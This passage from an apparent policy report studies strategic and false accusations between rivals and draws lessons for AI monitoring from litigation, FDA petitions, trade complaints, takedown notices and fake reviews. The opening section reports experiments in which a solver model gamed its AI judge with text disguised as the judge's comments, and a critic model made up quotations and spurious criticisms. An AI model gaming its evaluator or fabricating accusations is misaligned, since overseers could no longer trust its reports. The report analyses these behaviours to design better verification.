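In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and soon won almost every case, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully, so a similar limit on reports would weaken some true ones.

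With the limit in place, the contest was useful overall. A solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting text made to look like the judge's own comments, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. A self-interested accuser can therefore improve the target's behavior, much as McAfee and colleagues' model predicts for rivals who can sue.

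The benefit depended on the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply last made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. A final reply had made no difference with the stronger judge or in Elasky and colleagues' experiment with impartial critics. It seems to matter most when the critic has a motive to make false claims and the judge can't easily check the facts.

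Kenton and colleagues also report a less favorable result from similar work by Wells and colleagues in 2026. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain it. Both studies used mathematics, where a precise answer exists, so judges may do worse with vaguer rules.

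### Flaws found and flaws invented

AI critics also report flaws that don't exist when no rival is involved. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critics found more errors in code than people working without help, but reported some errors that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent errors than the critic did alone.

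Making a critic more willing to object usually increases both true and false accusations. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems with 20 violators, suppose a cautious critic catches 60% of the violators and wrongly accuses 1% of the others. It makes 12 true accusations and about 10 false ones. A more aggressive critic that catches 95% of the violators and wrongly accuses 10% of the others makes 19 true accusations and 98 false ones.

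*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small computer chip designs and found that they rarely missed faults but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often. They can also lead it to give convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its verdict, so a detailed explanation is weak evidence that an accusation is true.

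A reviewer from another developer introduces further errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), such reviewers raised 1,995 false alarms, of which 187 (about 9%) appeared to come from gaps or biases in the reviewer's own knowledge. Most of the 187 treated a real feature or tool as if it didn't exist. A rival's monitor could similarly report a new safety tool as a fabrication because it had never encountered the tool.

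Reviewers from another developer labelled 55% of their false alarms "major" or "critical", compared with 28% when a model reviewed work by the same model. They also used these labels more often for real faults (70% against 55%), and some of the supposed false alarms may have been real faults. A verifier therefore can't treat severe language as proof that a rival is exaggerating on purpose.

These code-review studies were designed to measure ordinary reviewing errors, not the effect of rewarding a reviewer for each rejection. A competitive reward like the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could lead reviewers to invent problems deliberately, in addition to making honest mistakes.

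### Judges who see what others think

When several rivals accuse the same target, the verifier must also decide how much weight to give their agreement. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested how other people's opinions affect AI systems. A model answered a question, read the views of six simulated people and answered again. Six AI judges then rated answers with and without seeing those views. The simulated people made claims about facts, such as what happens to swallowed gum, and had nothing to gain from anyone's failure.

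The opinions influenced the models' answers. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, the models' average support for one wrong answer was 14% when they saw no other views. It rose to 33% when all six people gave that wrong answer, and fell only to 9% when all six were right. If monitors read each other's accusations before writing their own, a false accusation could spread, and five matching reports might contain no more evidence than one.

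The opinions also changed how judges rated an identical answer, but the direction varied by model. Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ones when they were wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, so a platform can't correct for this with one standard adjustment. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could first rate the answer without the other views, then look at them and report whether its rating changes. A verifier could handle multiple accusations the same way, starting with the target's records.

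Even without outside opinions, the four small open-weight models acting as judges gave high ratings to only 73.3% of answers known to be correct. When they could see the answer key, that figure rose to 97.5%. Before relying on an AI verifier, a platform could test it on cases where the truth is known, including some with false accusations.

Agreement among AI systems can be misleading even when some of them are told to disagree. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 AI agents reviewed a report of a serious flaw, and all of them endorsed it, including those assigned to refute such reports. A single test of the software then showed that the flaw didn't exist.

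## Court records of sham litigation

For decades, US courts have heard cases in which competing firms accuse each other. A firm that believes a rival is suing only to burden it can bring its own case under antitrust law, which protects competition. It must then show that the rival's case is sham litigation, meaning a baseless lawsuit or petition used to harm a competitor through the process itself. This is difficult because US law usually lets a firm sue a rival even if its goal is to destroy that rival.

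### The right to petition against a rival

The rule comes from a dispute between railroads and truckers. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Tim Wu describes how the railroads paid for a publicity campaign against trucks and ran it through front groups that looked like independent civic organisations. Pennsylvania's governor then vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The truckers sued under antitrust law, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads in *Noerr*.

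Patel's *Free Markets and Free Speech* sets out the Court's reasons. Lobbying together is different from fixing prices together, officials need to know what people want, and Congress wrote antitrust law to regulate business, not politics. The First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government, so a broader reading of antitrust law might have been unconstitutional. The Court added that the government would lose valuable information if people couldn't speak on matters in which they had a financial interest. McAfee and colleagues use a model to make a similar case for letting well-informed rivals sue.

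Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, anyone who petitions a legislature, agency or court is generally immune from antitrust liability for doing so. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Pennington* (1965) that the petitioner's intent doesn't matter, and extended the protection to lawsuits in *California Motor Transport* (1972).

Shams are the exception. The Supreme Court's classic example is a firm that files frivolous objections to a competitor's licence application. The firm doesn't expect to block the licence and only wants to cause expense and delay.

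### The two-part test

Courts now use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993). A hotel in Palm Springs rented videodiscs to guests, who watched the films in their rooms. Columbia and seven other studios, which competed with the hotel for these viewers, sued it for copyright infringement. The hotel's owners replied that the suit was a sham. The studios lost the copyright case, but the Supreme Court ruled that it hadn't been a sham, using two steps:

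1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, which means that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it.
2. Only if it is baseless may a court examine the motive. The court then considers whether the plaintiff was using the process itself, and not the hoped-for outcome, to hurt a competitor.

A lawsuit that succeeds is therefore never a sham, but losing does not prove that a suit was baseless. The studios lost, yet they had some chance of winning because another appeals court had accepted a similar argument in a case about private screening rooms.

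The hotel's owners also wanted evidence about the studios' motives, such as whether the possible damages were large enough to justify the cost of suing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they weren't entitled to it, because the suit had passed the first step of the test. Even an internal memo proposing to sue a competitor until it ran out of money would make no difference if the claim was arguable.

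Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the first step was too generous, because a firm might have a realistic chance of some trivial success and still have no reasonable basis for suing.

### Suits that pay only because they hurt

*The Economics of Sham Litigation* (Klein, 1989), a report for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compares the legal definition with an economic one. Let $B$ be what the plaintiff expects to gain from winning, $X$ its gain from the harm the lawsuit does to a competitor whatever the verdict, and $L$ the cost of suing.

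If $B$ is greater than $L$, the suit is worth bringing on its merits, and lawyers and economists would normally allow it. If $B$ is zero and $X$ is greater than $L$, both would call it a sham. The dispute is about suits that have some chance of success but that the plaintiff would not bring without $X$.

Suppose suing costs 50, the chance of winning is worth 20 and delaying a competitor is worth 40. The plaintiff gains 10 on average but would lose 30 without the delay. Klein writes that courts have traditionally protected such suits so that people can go to court without fear of reprisal.

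AI could make this economic distinction much less useful by making accusations easy to make. The false report in the earlier example has a $B$ of 5 and an $L$ of 1, so it appears worth filing on its merits. A verifier would need evidence that the reporter had lied, because comparing $B$ with $L$ would not expose the lie.

### Repeated filings

A firm may also file many weak cases. In *California Motor Transport*, the Supreme Court described a sham as "a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims". Appeals courts disagree about whether the stricter 1993 test applies to each claim in such a pattern. According to Patel, five judge a series of cases as a whole, while two require every case to be baseless.

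Courts that judge a series of lawsuits as a whole must still decide when a series exists. The law firm Severson & Werson writes that the 1993 test covers one or a very few proceedings, while the leading decision on repeated suits involved 29. Separate motions within a lawsuit don't count as separate proceedings. An article published by the American Bar Association (2021) says lawyers can't reliably advise litigious clients on the risk of filing another suit against a rival. *9th Circuit reaffirms expansive First Amendment petition rights in real estate lawsuit* (London, Mulligan and Richardson, 2024) describes the same uncertainty in a more recent case about repeat litigants.

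Cooper and Kral (2024), in *Too Much Sham Pain?*, argue that courts should adjust the standard to the number of petitions, because a longer record contains more information. Their paper models judicial errors rather than counting cases. It uses a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of a record if the petitions were shams with its probability if they were genuine.

Suppose that genuine litigants win half of their cases and sham litigants win a tenth. A court that treated every losing case as a sham would catch 90% of shams but condemn half of the genuine cases. With 20 cases from each litigant, the court could instead condemn only those who won five or fewer. It would catch about 99% of sham litigants and condemn only about 2% of genuine ones. Cooper and Kral's main point is that, with enough petitions, a lower threshold can catch more shams and protect honest petitioners better.

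If every case had to be baseless, two wins out of 20 would protect a sham litigant. Orucevic's *A Machete for the Patent Thicket* (2022) also recommends a strict test for a single petition and a looser one for a pattern.

The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, but they often aren't. In the Fourth Circuit's *Navient Solutions, LLC v. Jeffrey Lohman* (2025), the student-loan company Navient accused lawyers and debt-relief businesses of running a lawsuit mill. Navient said the defendants told borrowers to stop paying and to withdraw their consent to automated calls, and that the lawyers brought a claim once a borrower had logged about 40 calls. The law provides for at least $500 per illegal call, so 40 calls could be worth $20,000.

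The appeal covered 61 of these cases. Navient had settled 37 and won 4, and the other side had dropped 20. The settlements cost Navient about $1.5 million in payments and cancelled debt. A jury awarded Navient $2.16 million, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Fourth Circuit agreed. The appeals court saw likely signs of bad faith, but all the cases depended on what counted as an automatic dialling system, and courts disagreed about that when the borrowers sued. The claims were therefore arguable, and Navient hadn't proved they were shams.

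Navient and the businesses it sued weren't competitors, but rival AI developers could exploit an unclear rule in the same way. If a ban on "misleading" behavior has two plausible readings, a developer could file 100 reports under the harsher one, and every report would be arguable. They would succeed or fail together, so the verifier would learn little from counting them. The verifier could decide one report first and put the others on hold.

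### Lies that succeed

The sham exception is also a poor fit for a firm that lies because it wants to win. In the Third Circuit's *In re: Merck Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Litigation* (2024), doctors who had bought Merck's mumps vaccine said that the company had misled the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by hiding that doses could become too weak before they expired, and by using a flawed trial to keep the claims on its label. To sell a competing vaccine, GSK had to show that its product was as good as the label said Merck's was. The doctors said this delayed GSK by more than a decade.

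The Third Circuit called some of the evidence troubling but ruled that Merck was immune because it had wanted and obtained the FDA's approval, and so was using the outcome of the process, not the process itself. The ruling doesn't bind later courts, and the case was about Merck's statements on its own product, not an accusation against a competitor.

By the same reasoning, a reporter that lied to get its rival banned would not be running a sham, because it did want the ban. It would be even safer if the verifier believed the lie, because a successful petition counts as reasonable. The harm an investigation does to the rival is only part of what a reporter gains from a false report, so a rule against shams alone would miss many fabricated reports.

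Other US courts are less tolerant of lies. In a 1965 case that Wu discusses, the Supreme Court held that enforcing a patent obtained by deliberately deceiving the patent office can violate antitrust law. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports stronger antitrust enforcement, says that every other appeals court to consider the question has rejected immunity for knowing lies to bodies that decide individual cases. The institute wants a separate exception for misrepresentation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Merck case in October 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Chatom Primary Care, P.C., v. Merck & Co., Inc.*, 2025), so the disagreement among appeals courts remains.

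Courts may also punish what a firm does before it files. In 2026, a federal court in Pennsylvania let Uber and FedEx continue a sham-litigation case against a personal injury law firm and affiliated doctors. The law firm Dechert reports that the court refused to protect conduct before the lawsuits and outside the litigation process. At this early stage, the court decided only whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether they were true.

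### Klein's count of sham claims

Klein also examined how often firms accused each other of sham litigation and which of these claims the courts dismissed. Few plaintiffs say they are suing to harm a competitor, so Klein looked for antitrust cases in which someone had alleged this. The report calls these cases "countersuits" because they respond to another legal action.

A database search found 402 citations of *California Motor Transport* in federal decisions issued between 1972 and the end of 1985. Klein kept the cases that alleged a sham in a court or in an agency proceeding about a single dispute, and merged multiple decisions about the same case, which left 117 countersuits. For each one, Klein used the published decisions to record who had allegedly attacked whom, where and with what effect. These details were allegations, not proven facts.

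More than 63% of the countersuits alleged significant litigation costs. Over 40% alleged that the sham litigation had blocked or delayed a firm's growth or entry into a market, while only 7% alleged that it had driven a firm out. If these claims are typical, firms use sham litigation more to keep competitors small than to eliminate them. More than 30% of the disputes were about licences or other restrictions on entry. A rule that requires an AI model to pass review before release would create similar opportunities to obstruct rivals.

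Courts dismissed 44 of the countersuits at the first stage and let 73 (62.4%) continue. At this stage, a court mostly considers whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened, so the 62.4% isn't the share of lawsuits that really were shams.

Klein then checked whether the countersuits that continued described a plausible attack on competition. In the broadest version of this check, the alleged attacker had to be a competitor or part of a conspiracy, and the target had to be an existing or new competitor. The alleged sham also had to have hindered the target's entry or growth, or driven it out of the market.

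| Did the countersuit describe such an attack? | Dismissed | Allowed to continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 37 | 48 |
| No | 33 | 36 | 69 |

Judges allowed 77% of the plausible countersuits to continue, but also 52% of the others. This is evidence that judges paid some attention to the economics, but only two of the six sets of criteria that Klein tried had a statistically significant relationship with the outcome.

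Klein suggests that courts were letting through too many weak claims of sham litigation, and estimates that a simple economic screen could have nearly doubled the number of dismissals. The report acknowledges another possibility, that the criteria missed some real shams.

The count does little to support claims that the problem is growing rapidly. The number of countersuits rose in about 1977, then settled at roughly a dozen a year, with no clear trend. These figures predate the 1993 test, which made shams harder to prove. More recent work, including Cooper and Kral's, has focused on what the test should be rather than on repeating the count.

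### Shams that leave no record

A year with a dozen countersuits could have had more than a dozen sham lawsuits, because a target may settle if fighting back costs too much, and settlements rarely appear in published decisions. The records will contain 50 cases whether firms file 1,000 sham lawsuits and targets challenge 5% of them, or firms file 100 and targets challenge half.

The cases that reach a decision aren't a random sample either. Klein notes that strong countersuits may settle early, while firms may never file the weakest ones. The remaining cases tend to be hard to predict, so the records are a poor guide to how accurately judges would handle ordinary accusations.

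A claim of sham litigation can also be a tactic. A defendant who wins an antitrust countersuit can recover three times its losses, so the threat of one may push an honest plaintiff to settle cheaply. Klein calls a countersuit brought for this purpose a "sham-sham" suit. Nearly 8% of the countersuits involved firms with no competitive or market relationship, which Klein takes as a sign that defendants may use this tactic.

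AI reporting systems would face the same difficulty if targets could accuse their accusers. A low number of complaints about false reports might mean that false reports are rare or that small developers can't afford to contest them. A high number might come from violators trying to discredit accurate reporters. The organiser could better estimate how common false reports are by investigating a random sample of all reports, including settled and undisputed ones.

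### How wide the exception should be

In *Strategic Litigation and Antitrust Petitioning Immunity*, Hakun (2022) argues that the sham exception is far too narrow. Sophisticated firms can choose claims that have some merit and also damage a competitor, and a single plausible argument then protects them, however harmful their motives. Hakun considers this especially common in the drug industry, where a patent holder's legal action can delay a cheaper generic drug.

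Hakun would drop the requirement that a suit be baseless. Courts would instead consider whether the suit harms competition, whether the plaintiff specifically intended that harm and whether it gave up profit to sue. Patel would have courts compare the legitimate gains from a series of lawsuits with the harm the suits do to competition. Wu goes further and wants the Supreme Court or Congress to abolish the doctrine, so that firms would have to rely on the First Amendment. Wu argues that the amendment protects honest lobbying but not bribery or lying to an agency.

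The main objection to a wider exception is that it would deter legitimate lawsuits. Suppose an honest firm expects to gain 30 by suing a competitor that has broken the law. If there is a one-in-five chance that the competitor will respond with a sham claim that costs 200 to fight, the expected cost of that claim is 40, which is more than the firm expects to gain. The firm won't sue, even if it is certain to defeat the sham claim.

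Motive is also a poor way to tell good suits from bad ones. Stevens wrote that judges may presume "every litigant intends harm to his adversary". Hakun's article also quotes the antitrust scholar James Hurwitz's concern that a firm with many rivals may need to bring many cases to protect one legitimate interest, and that an outsider could mistake this for a campaign to block competition.

Neither side has good evidence of how common its problem is. Klein's results suggest that courts between 1972 and 1985 often let doubtful sham claims continue, which supports the worry about chilling. Hakun criticises the stricter rules that followed in 1993, so both could be right about their own period. Cooper and Kral's proposal is the most promising compromise for frequent reporters, but it can't help with a firm that makes one well-timed accusation against its main rival.

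### Intent and immunity in AI reporting

Proving intent is difficult even when a lawsuit is baseless. The drug company AbbVie asked the Supreme Court whether a judge may infer bad intent from the fact that a suit is baseless, without evidence that the company knew it lacked merit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), a business lobby, filed a brief defending the right to petition. The Court declined to hear the case.

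That inference is reasonable for a large company with experienced lawyers, who should recognise a hopeless claim. It is much weaker for an AI monitor, which may raise a baseless alarm by mistake, as some models did in the Petri tests. A verifier would need other evidence of a lie, such as the monitor's logs.

The organisers of a private reporting system may have more freedom than US courts do. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects petitions to the government, so it would probably cover a report that an AI developer sends to a federal agency, but it might not cover one sent to a social media platform or an industry body. Wu cites *Allied Tube*, in which the Supreme Court denied immunity to a firm that had manipulated a private standard-setting organisation to exclude a competitor's product. Courts disagree about whether the doctrine covers private arbitration, as the Fourth Circuit noted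 in the Navient case.

A platform could therefore require bonds or penalise reckless reports in its terms of use, even if an agency could not easily impose the same rules. But a rival that disliked those terms could take its accusation to a regulator instead.

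## Records of strategic complaints to regulators and online platforms

Court records of sham litigation leave out targets that gave in quietly. Regulators and online platforms log complaints as they arrive, so their data cover many more accusations, including those that nobody contested. Some datasets also include each complaint's date, its outcome and the delay it caused.

The data rarely show what the complainant believed. A high rejection rate suggests weak complaints, and a filing just before a rival's launch suggests a strategic motive, but neither proves that the complainant lied.

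### Petitions against generic drugs

Once the patents on a brand-name drug expire, other companies can sell cheaper generic versions if the FDA approves them. Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action. A doctor might file one to raise a safety concern, and a brand-name company can file one to argue that the FDA shouldn't approve a competitor's generic without further tests.

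FDAnews' *FDAAA's Citizen Petition Reforms Failing to Stem Generic-Halting Hijinks* describes a study of citizen petitions to the FDA from 2001 to 2010. Michael Carrier and Daryl Wander found that brand-name drug companies filed 68% of the petitions, and that 78% of those companies' petitions targeted generics. The FDA denied 81% of petitions in that period.

Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, put the denial rate for 2011 to 2015 at 92% among petitions under section 505(q), the part of US drug law that covers requests about pending applications for generics and similar products. According to FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, the agency resolved 105 such petitions in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, denying 69% completely and another 25% in part. The combined share is 93%, so the two sources probably differ mainly in how they classify mixed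 decisions.

The classification matters because a mixed decision may be a response to an exaggerated report that contains one sound request and several bad ones. From 2008 to 2023, the FDA granted 4% of these petitions in full and 22% in part, so it accepted at least part of about a quarter of them.

The timing of petitions is better evidence of strategy. Feldman and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, argue that companies file late as a last attempt to delay competition. According to GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions*, the researchers examined 158 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic. Companies filed 60 of them (38%) in the year before the FDA approved the generic.

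The researchers concede that some companies may have discovered a problem late. A company may also have no reason to comment on a generic drug until one is close to approval. But the FDA has said that many petitions relied on data the petitioner could have used earlier.

A petition that fails can still be worth a lot if it delays a competitor. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites an estimate that petitions held up generic versions of the insomnia drug Ambien for 1,225 days, during which its maker, Sanofi, sold $3.1 billion of the drug. That is about $2.5 million a day, though Sanofi would have kept some of those sales even if generics had arrived sooner.

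### Whether the 2007 reform worked

Congress added section 505(q) in 2007 to stop companies from gaining by such delays. The FDA may no longer delay an approval because of a petition unless it decides the delay is necessary to protect public health. It has to consider the petition separately from the application and answer within 150 days, and it can't extend the deadline even if the petitioner agrees. If it delays an approval, it has 30 days to tell the applicant why and what further data would help.

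The law also requires petitioners to certify when they first learned of the information they rely on, and that they have included the unfavorable information they know of. A similar rule for AI monitors would help with a reporter that withholds a true report until a rival's product launch. The verifier could still act on the violation but penalise the reporter for the delay.

The reform seemed to fail at first. In 2012, Carrier and Wander found that it hadn't changed brand-name companies' behavior and that petitions were still increasing. The FDA's later figures look much better:

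| Fiscal year | 505(q) petitions resolved |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 14 |
| 2013 | 27 |
| 2017 | 28 |
| 2018 | 21 |
| 2019 | 8 |
| 2021 | 3 |
| 2023 | 3 |

In fiscal 2023, the FDA approved 841 applications of the kinds these petitions can target, and petitions delayed none of them. Delays had already become rare. FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* corrects a report for 2017 that listed a 28-day delay to one drug, because the delay belonged to 2016 and the agency had already counted it then.

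These counts include only delays that the FDA attributes to a petition, so they may miss an extra month that a reviewer spends on an application because a petition raised doubts about it. Still, the difference from the Ambien case is large. Generic Ambien reached the US market in 2007, so its delay came before the reform.

The cause of the fall in petitions is less certain. The FDA issued draft guidance in October 2018, completed in September 2019, saying that it would name petitions filed mainly to cause delay and refer them to the FTC. The number of petitions resolved fell sharply in fiscal 2019, when companies had seen the draft but not the final version. The guidance also set out which petitions the agency counts under 505(q), so some of the fall may come from a change in counting. The FDA says only that the guidance may have contributed, and it still doubts that 505(q) discourages baseless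 petitions.

Companies may also have moved to other tactics. Carrier's *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018) notes that brand-name companies have restricted the distribution of their drugs so that generic makers can't get the samples they need.

Actual punishment probably explains little of the fall. The FDA didn't identify any petition in fiscal 2023 as an attempt to delay a competitor. The FTC did sue one company, ViroPharma, in 2017, alleging that it had made 43 filings with the FDA to hold off generic versions of an antibiotic. An appeals court ruled against the FTC in 2019 because the filings had ended about five years before the suit, and the power the FTC had used applied only to a company that was breaking the law or about to do so.

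The reform made petitions less harmful to their targets, but it moved some of the burden to the FDA and other petitioners. The agency must put 505(q) petitions ahead of other work, including petitions that raise safety concerns, and it has met most of its deadlines partly by taking staff away from that work. An AI platform that promised a quick decision on every accusation between rivals could neglect reports from bystanders in the same way.

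### Complaints that reduce imports

Firms can also use antidumping law against competitors. Dumping means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home or costs to make. US producers can petition their government to investigate foreign competitors for dumping and impose an extra duty on their goods.

Prusa (2021), in *Why are so many antidumping petitions withdrawn?*, first published in 1992, reports that only a third of US antidumping cases ended in duties. Nearly as many ended because the petitioners withdrew or someone else terminated the case voluntarily. The withdrawn cases affected trade at least as much as those that led to duties.

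Prusa explains this with a bargaining model in which even a petition with little chance of success can benefit both sides. Suppose a domestic and a foreign firm each sell 100 units at a price of 10, and each unit costs 9 to make. Each firm earns 100. If both raise their price to 12 and their sales fall to 80 units each, each earns 240. The petition gives the foreign firm a reason to agree to the higher price, because fighting the petition is expensive and could end in a duty. The domestic firm then withdraws its petition, and customers pay the higher price.

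Such settlements may violate antitrust law, and they may be less common than Prusa's model suggests. Monthly import data show that prices and quantities changed as they would under collusion in only a few of the withdrawn cases.

The investigation alone can also reduce imports. Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak studied US cases from 1980 to 1985 and estimated in 1994 that imports fell during an investigation by about half as much as they would have under a duty. They distinguished "outcome filers", which want the duty, from "process filers", which seem to want the investigation itself.

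Importers have good reason to buy less while a case is open, because they don't know when they sign a contract what the goods will eventually cost. The government can demand deposits for provisional duties roughly five months after the petition, well before its final decision.

US customs rules on duty evasion work similarly. Diaz Trade Law's *A Court Just Blocked an EAPA Evasion Action* explains that a competitor needs only a "reasonable allegation" that an importer is evading antidumping duties. Customs must then open an investigation within 15 business days. If it has a reasonable suspicion, it must impose interim measures within 90 days, but it has up to 300 days to reach a final decision. An innocent importer could therefore be subject to the measures for about seven months. Diaz Trade Law advises importers, and its article covers a case with unusually high stakes, since the duty rate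 was 519%.

Prusa's model suggests that when AI developers monitor each other, one could accuse another of breaking a safety rule and then drop the accusation in return for a promise to stay out of a market. If the accusation was true, the violation would continue. To prevent this, the verifier could finish checking withdrawn reports and require the two companies to disclose any deal.

### Public contracts

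In US government contracting, rivals' complaints often lead to a remedy. A company that loses a federal contract can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional agency. The protest alleges that the purchasing agency broke its own purchasing rules, for example by accepting an offer that didn't meet the requirements. The protest is formally against the agency, but the winning bidder may lose the contract. Only actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest may protest, so complainants are nearly always competitors.

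GAO received 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025 and decided 380 on their merits, of which it upheld 53, or 14% (GAO, 2025). However, protesters obtained some relief in 52% of cases, mostly because agencies chose to correct something before GAO ruled.

The share of justified protests could be above or below 52%. Agencies don't report why they take corrective action, and some may give in to an unfounded protest because that is quicker than defending the contract. Some protesters may have been right but lacked proof. The 14% is an even less reliable estimate because agencies tend to settle the strongest protests, a selection effect that Klein also noted in court records.

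One large dispute can also distort the figures. In fiscal 2023, GAO upheld 31% of the protests it decided, about twice the usual share. Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* attributes that year's rise in filings to one large procurement that drew many protests. Many successful complaints about one mistake don't show that complainants in general have become more reliable.

A timely protest usually puts the contract on hold until GAO decides, which can take up to 100 days. An existing supplier may benefit from the delay if the agency extends its old contract. But there was no hold in a fiscal 2025 case over Air Force satellite terminals. The Air Force had told bidders that their terminals must already be certified when they submitted their offers. It then chose iGov Technologies, whose terminal still needed a modification and a new certification, and a competitor, ATP Gov, protested.

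GAO agreed with ATP and recommended that the Air Force reevaluate the offers or rewrite the requirements. But ATP had protested too late for an automatic hold, so iGov had been working on the order for months. The Air Force refused to start again because of the cost and delay, and agreed to pay only ATP's protest costs.

ATP stood to gain from its accusation, and the accusation was true. Buying ATP's terminals would have cost taxpayers about $300 million, compared with $180 million for iGov's. ATP said it could have offered a more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait. The rule the Air Force announced had put an honest bidder at a disadvantage, whether or not the Air Force got a good deal.

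That case was unusual. In fiscal 2026, agencies followed every recommendation. GAO again met all its deadlines, although it extended some by up to 43 days because of a government shutdown.

GAO also settles some protests informally. In the most common procedure, a GAO lawyer tells both sides who is likely to win, and the likely loser usually concedes. GAO used informal methods in 53 cases in fiscal 2025 and succeeded in 91% of them. An AI verifier could give a similar early opinion, which would shorten the process for innocent targets. It would do little to stop a reporter that files complaints to cause delay, unless conceding early reduced a penalty such as a forfeited bond.

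Some members of Congress think that too many protests are frivolous. The 2026 defence authorisation act includes a loser-pays rule that can apply in certain circumstances. Three lawyers at Covington & Burling reply in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) that GAO's data show no wave of frivolous filings. Firms like theirs earn money from protests, but a 39% fall in filings since 2016, reported by Jenner & Block, supports their claim. Protesters obtain relief in about half of all cases, so a large penalty for losing could deter many justified protests.

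### Copyright notices

Online platforms often act on a complaint before anyone has checked it. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform can avoid liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. The user can send a counter-notice, and if the complainant doesn't sue, the platform restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice. A shop whose product page is removed in early December could lose most of its Christmas sales, even if the complainant never defends the notice.

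*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from a set of about 108 million, nearly all sent to Google's web search over six months in 2013. In 4.2% of the sample, the material plainly didn't match the work that the complainant claimed to own, which would amount to about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. Another 28.4% were of questionable validity, for instance because the use might have been lawful.

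Most of these requests came from automated systems that large copyright owners used to find pirated copies. A mismatch proves that a request was wrong, but a badly designed search program can cause a mismatch even when nobody intends to hurt a competitor. The three researchers also studied requests to Google's image search, which came more often from individuals and small businesses. Seven in ten of those requests were questionable. After the researchers excluded one very prolific sender, more than a third of the rest were still questionable.

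A 2006 study has better evidence of rivalry. Urban and Laura Quilter found that 57% of the notices asking Google to remove search results came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. Many of those notices may have been justified, since competitors sometimes copy each other's text and photographs.

More recent records include fabricated complaints. YouTube reported that in the first half of 2021, more than 8% of the videos targeted for removal through its public web form were the subject of abusive requests, such as false claims of ownership. The rate was far lower for tools that YouTube restricts to approved copyright owners. In 2023, Google sued two people for allegedly using at least 65 accounts to file false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many belonging to competing online shops. Reputation scores for individual accounts would do little to stop someone who can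 spread false notices across that many accounts.

Under US copyright law, a complainant who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing has to pay for the damage. But in *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a US appeals court held that a sincere belief is enough to avoid liability, even if it is unreasonable. This protects honest mistakes, but it also gives firms little reason to make their automated systems more accurate. Under a similar rule, a developer would not be liable if its AI monitor wrongly accused thousands of rivals in good faith.

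### Fake reviews of nearby hotels

A bad review is an accusation that usually goes unchecked. *Promotional Reviews*, by Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier (2014), presents a way to estimate how many bad reviews come from competitors without identifying individual fakes.

One study compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel websites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through its site. Real faults, such as dirty rooms, should lower a hotel's ratings on both sites. Fake reviews should appear mainly on TripAdvisor, where they cost almost nothing to post.

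The researchers then looked at which hotels had neighbors with a motive to cheat. A small independent hotel gains as much as a chain hotel from driving guests away from a neighboring hotel, but it has less to lose if it gets caught, because a scandal at one branch of a chain can damage the whole brand.

Hotels with another hotel within half a kilometer had a larger share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than isolated hotels. The difference was greater when the neighbor was an independent hotel with a small owner. By one estimate, such a neighbor added about six fake negative reviews, when an average hotel had about 120 TripAdvisor reviews in total.

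Any difference between the guests who use the two websites wouldn't by itself explain why the gap depends on who owns the hotel next door. The study is therefore unusually good evidence of strategic false reports, although it can't be used to identify which of a hotel's bad reviews are fake. It also suggests that small firms may pose a greater risk of false reporting than large ones when reports are anonymous and the main deterrent is loss of reputation.

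If a hotel review site accepts reviews only from confirmed customers, anyone who wants to post a fake review must first pay for a room. An AI platform could similarly accept reports only from agents that have dealt with the target, as Xiong and colleagues recommend for agent ratings, but it would then lose reports from witnesses who saw a violation without taking part in the transaction. Another option is to punish fake reviews. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned businesses from buying or selling them, with fines of more than $50,000 per violation, but investigators still have to find out who wrote the reviews.

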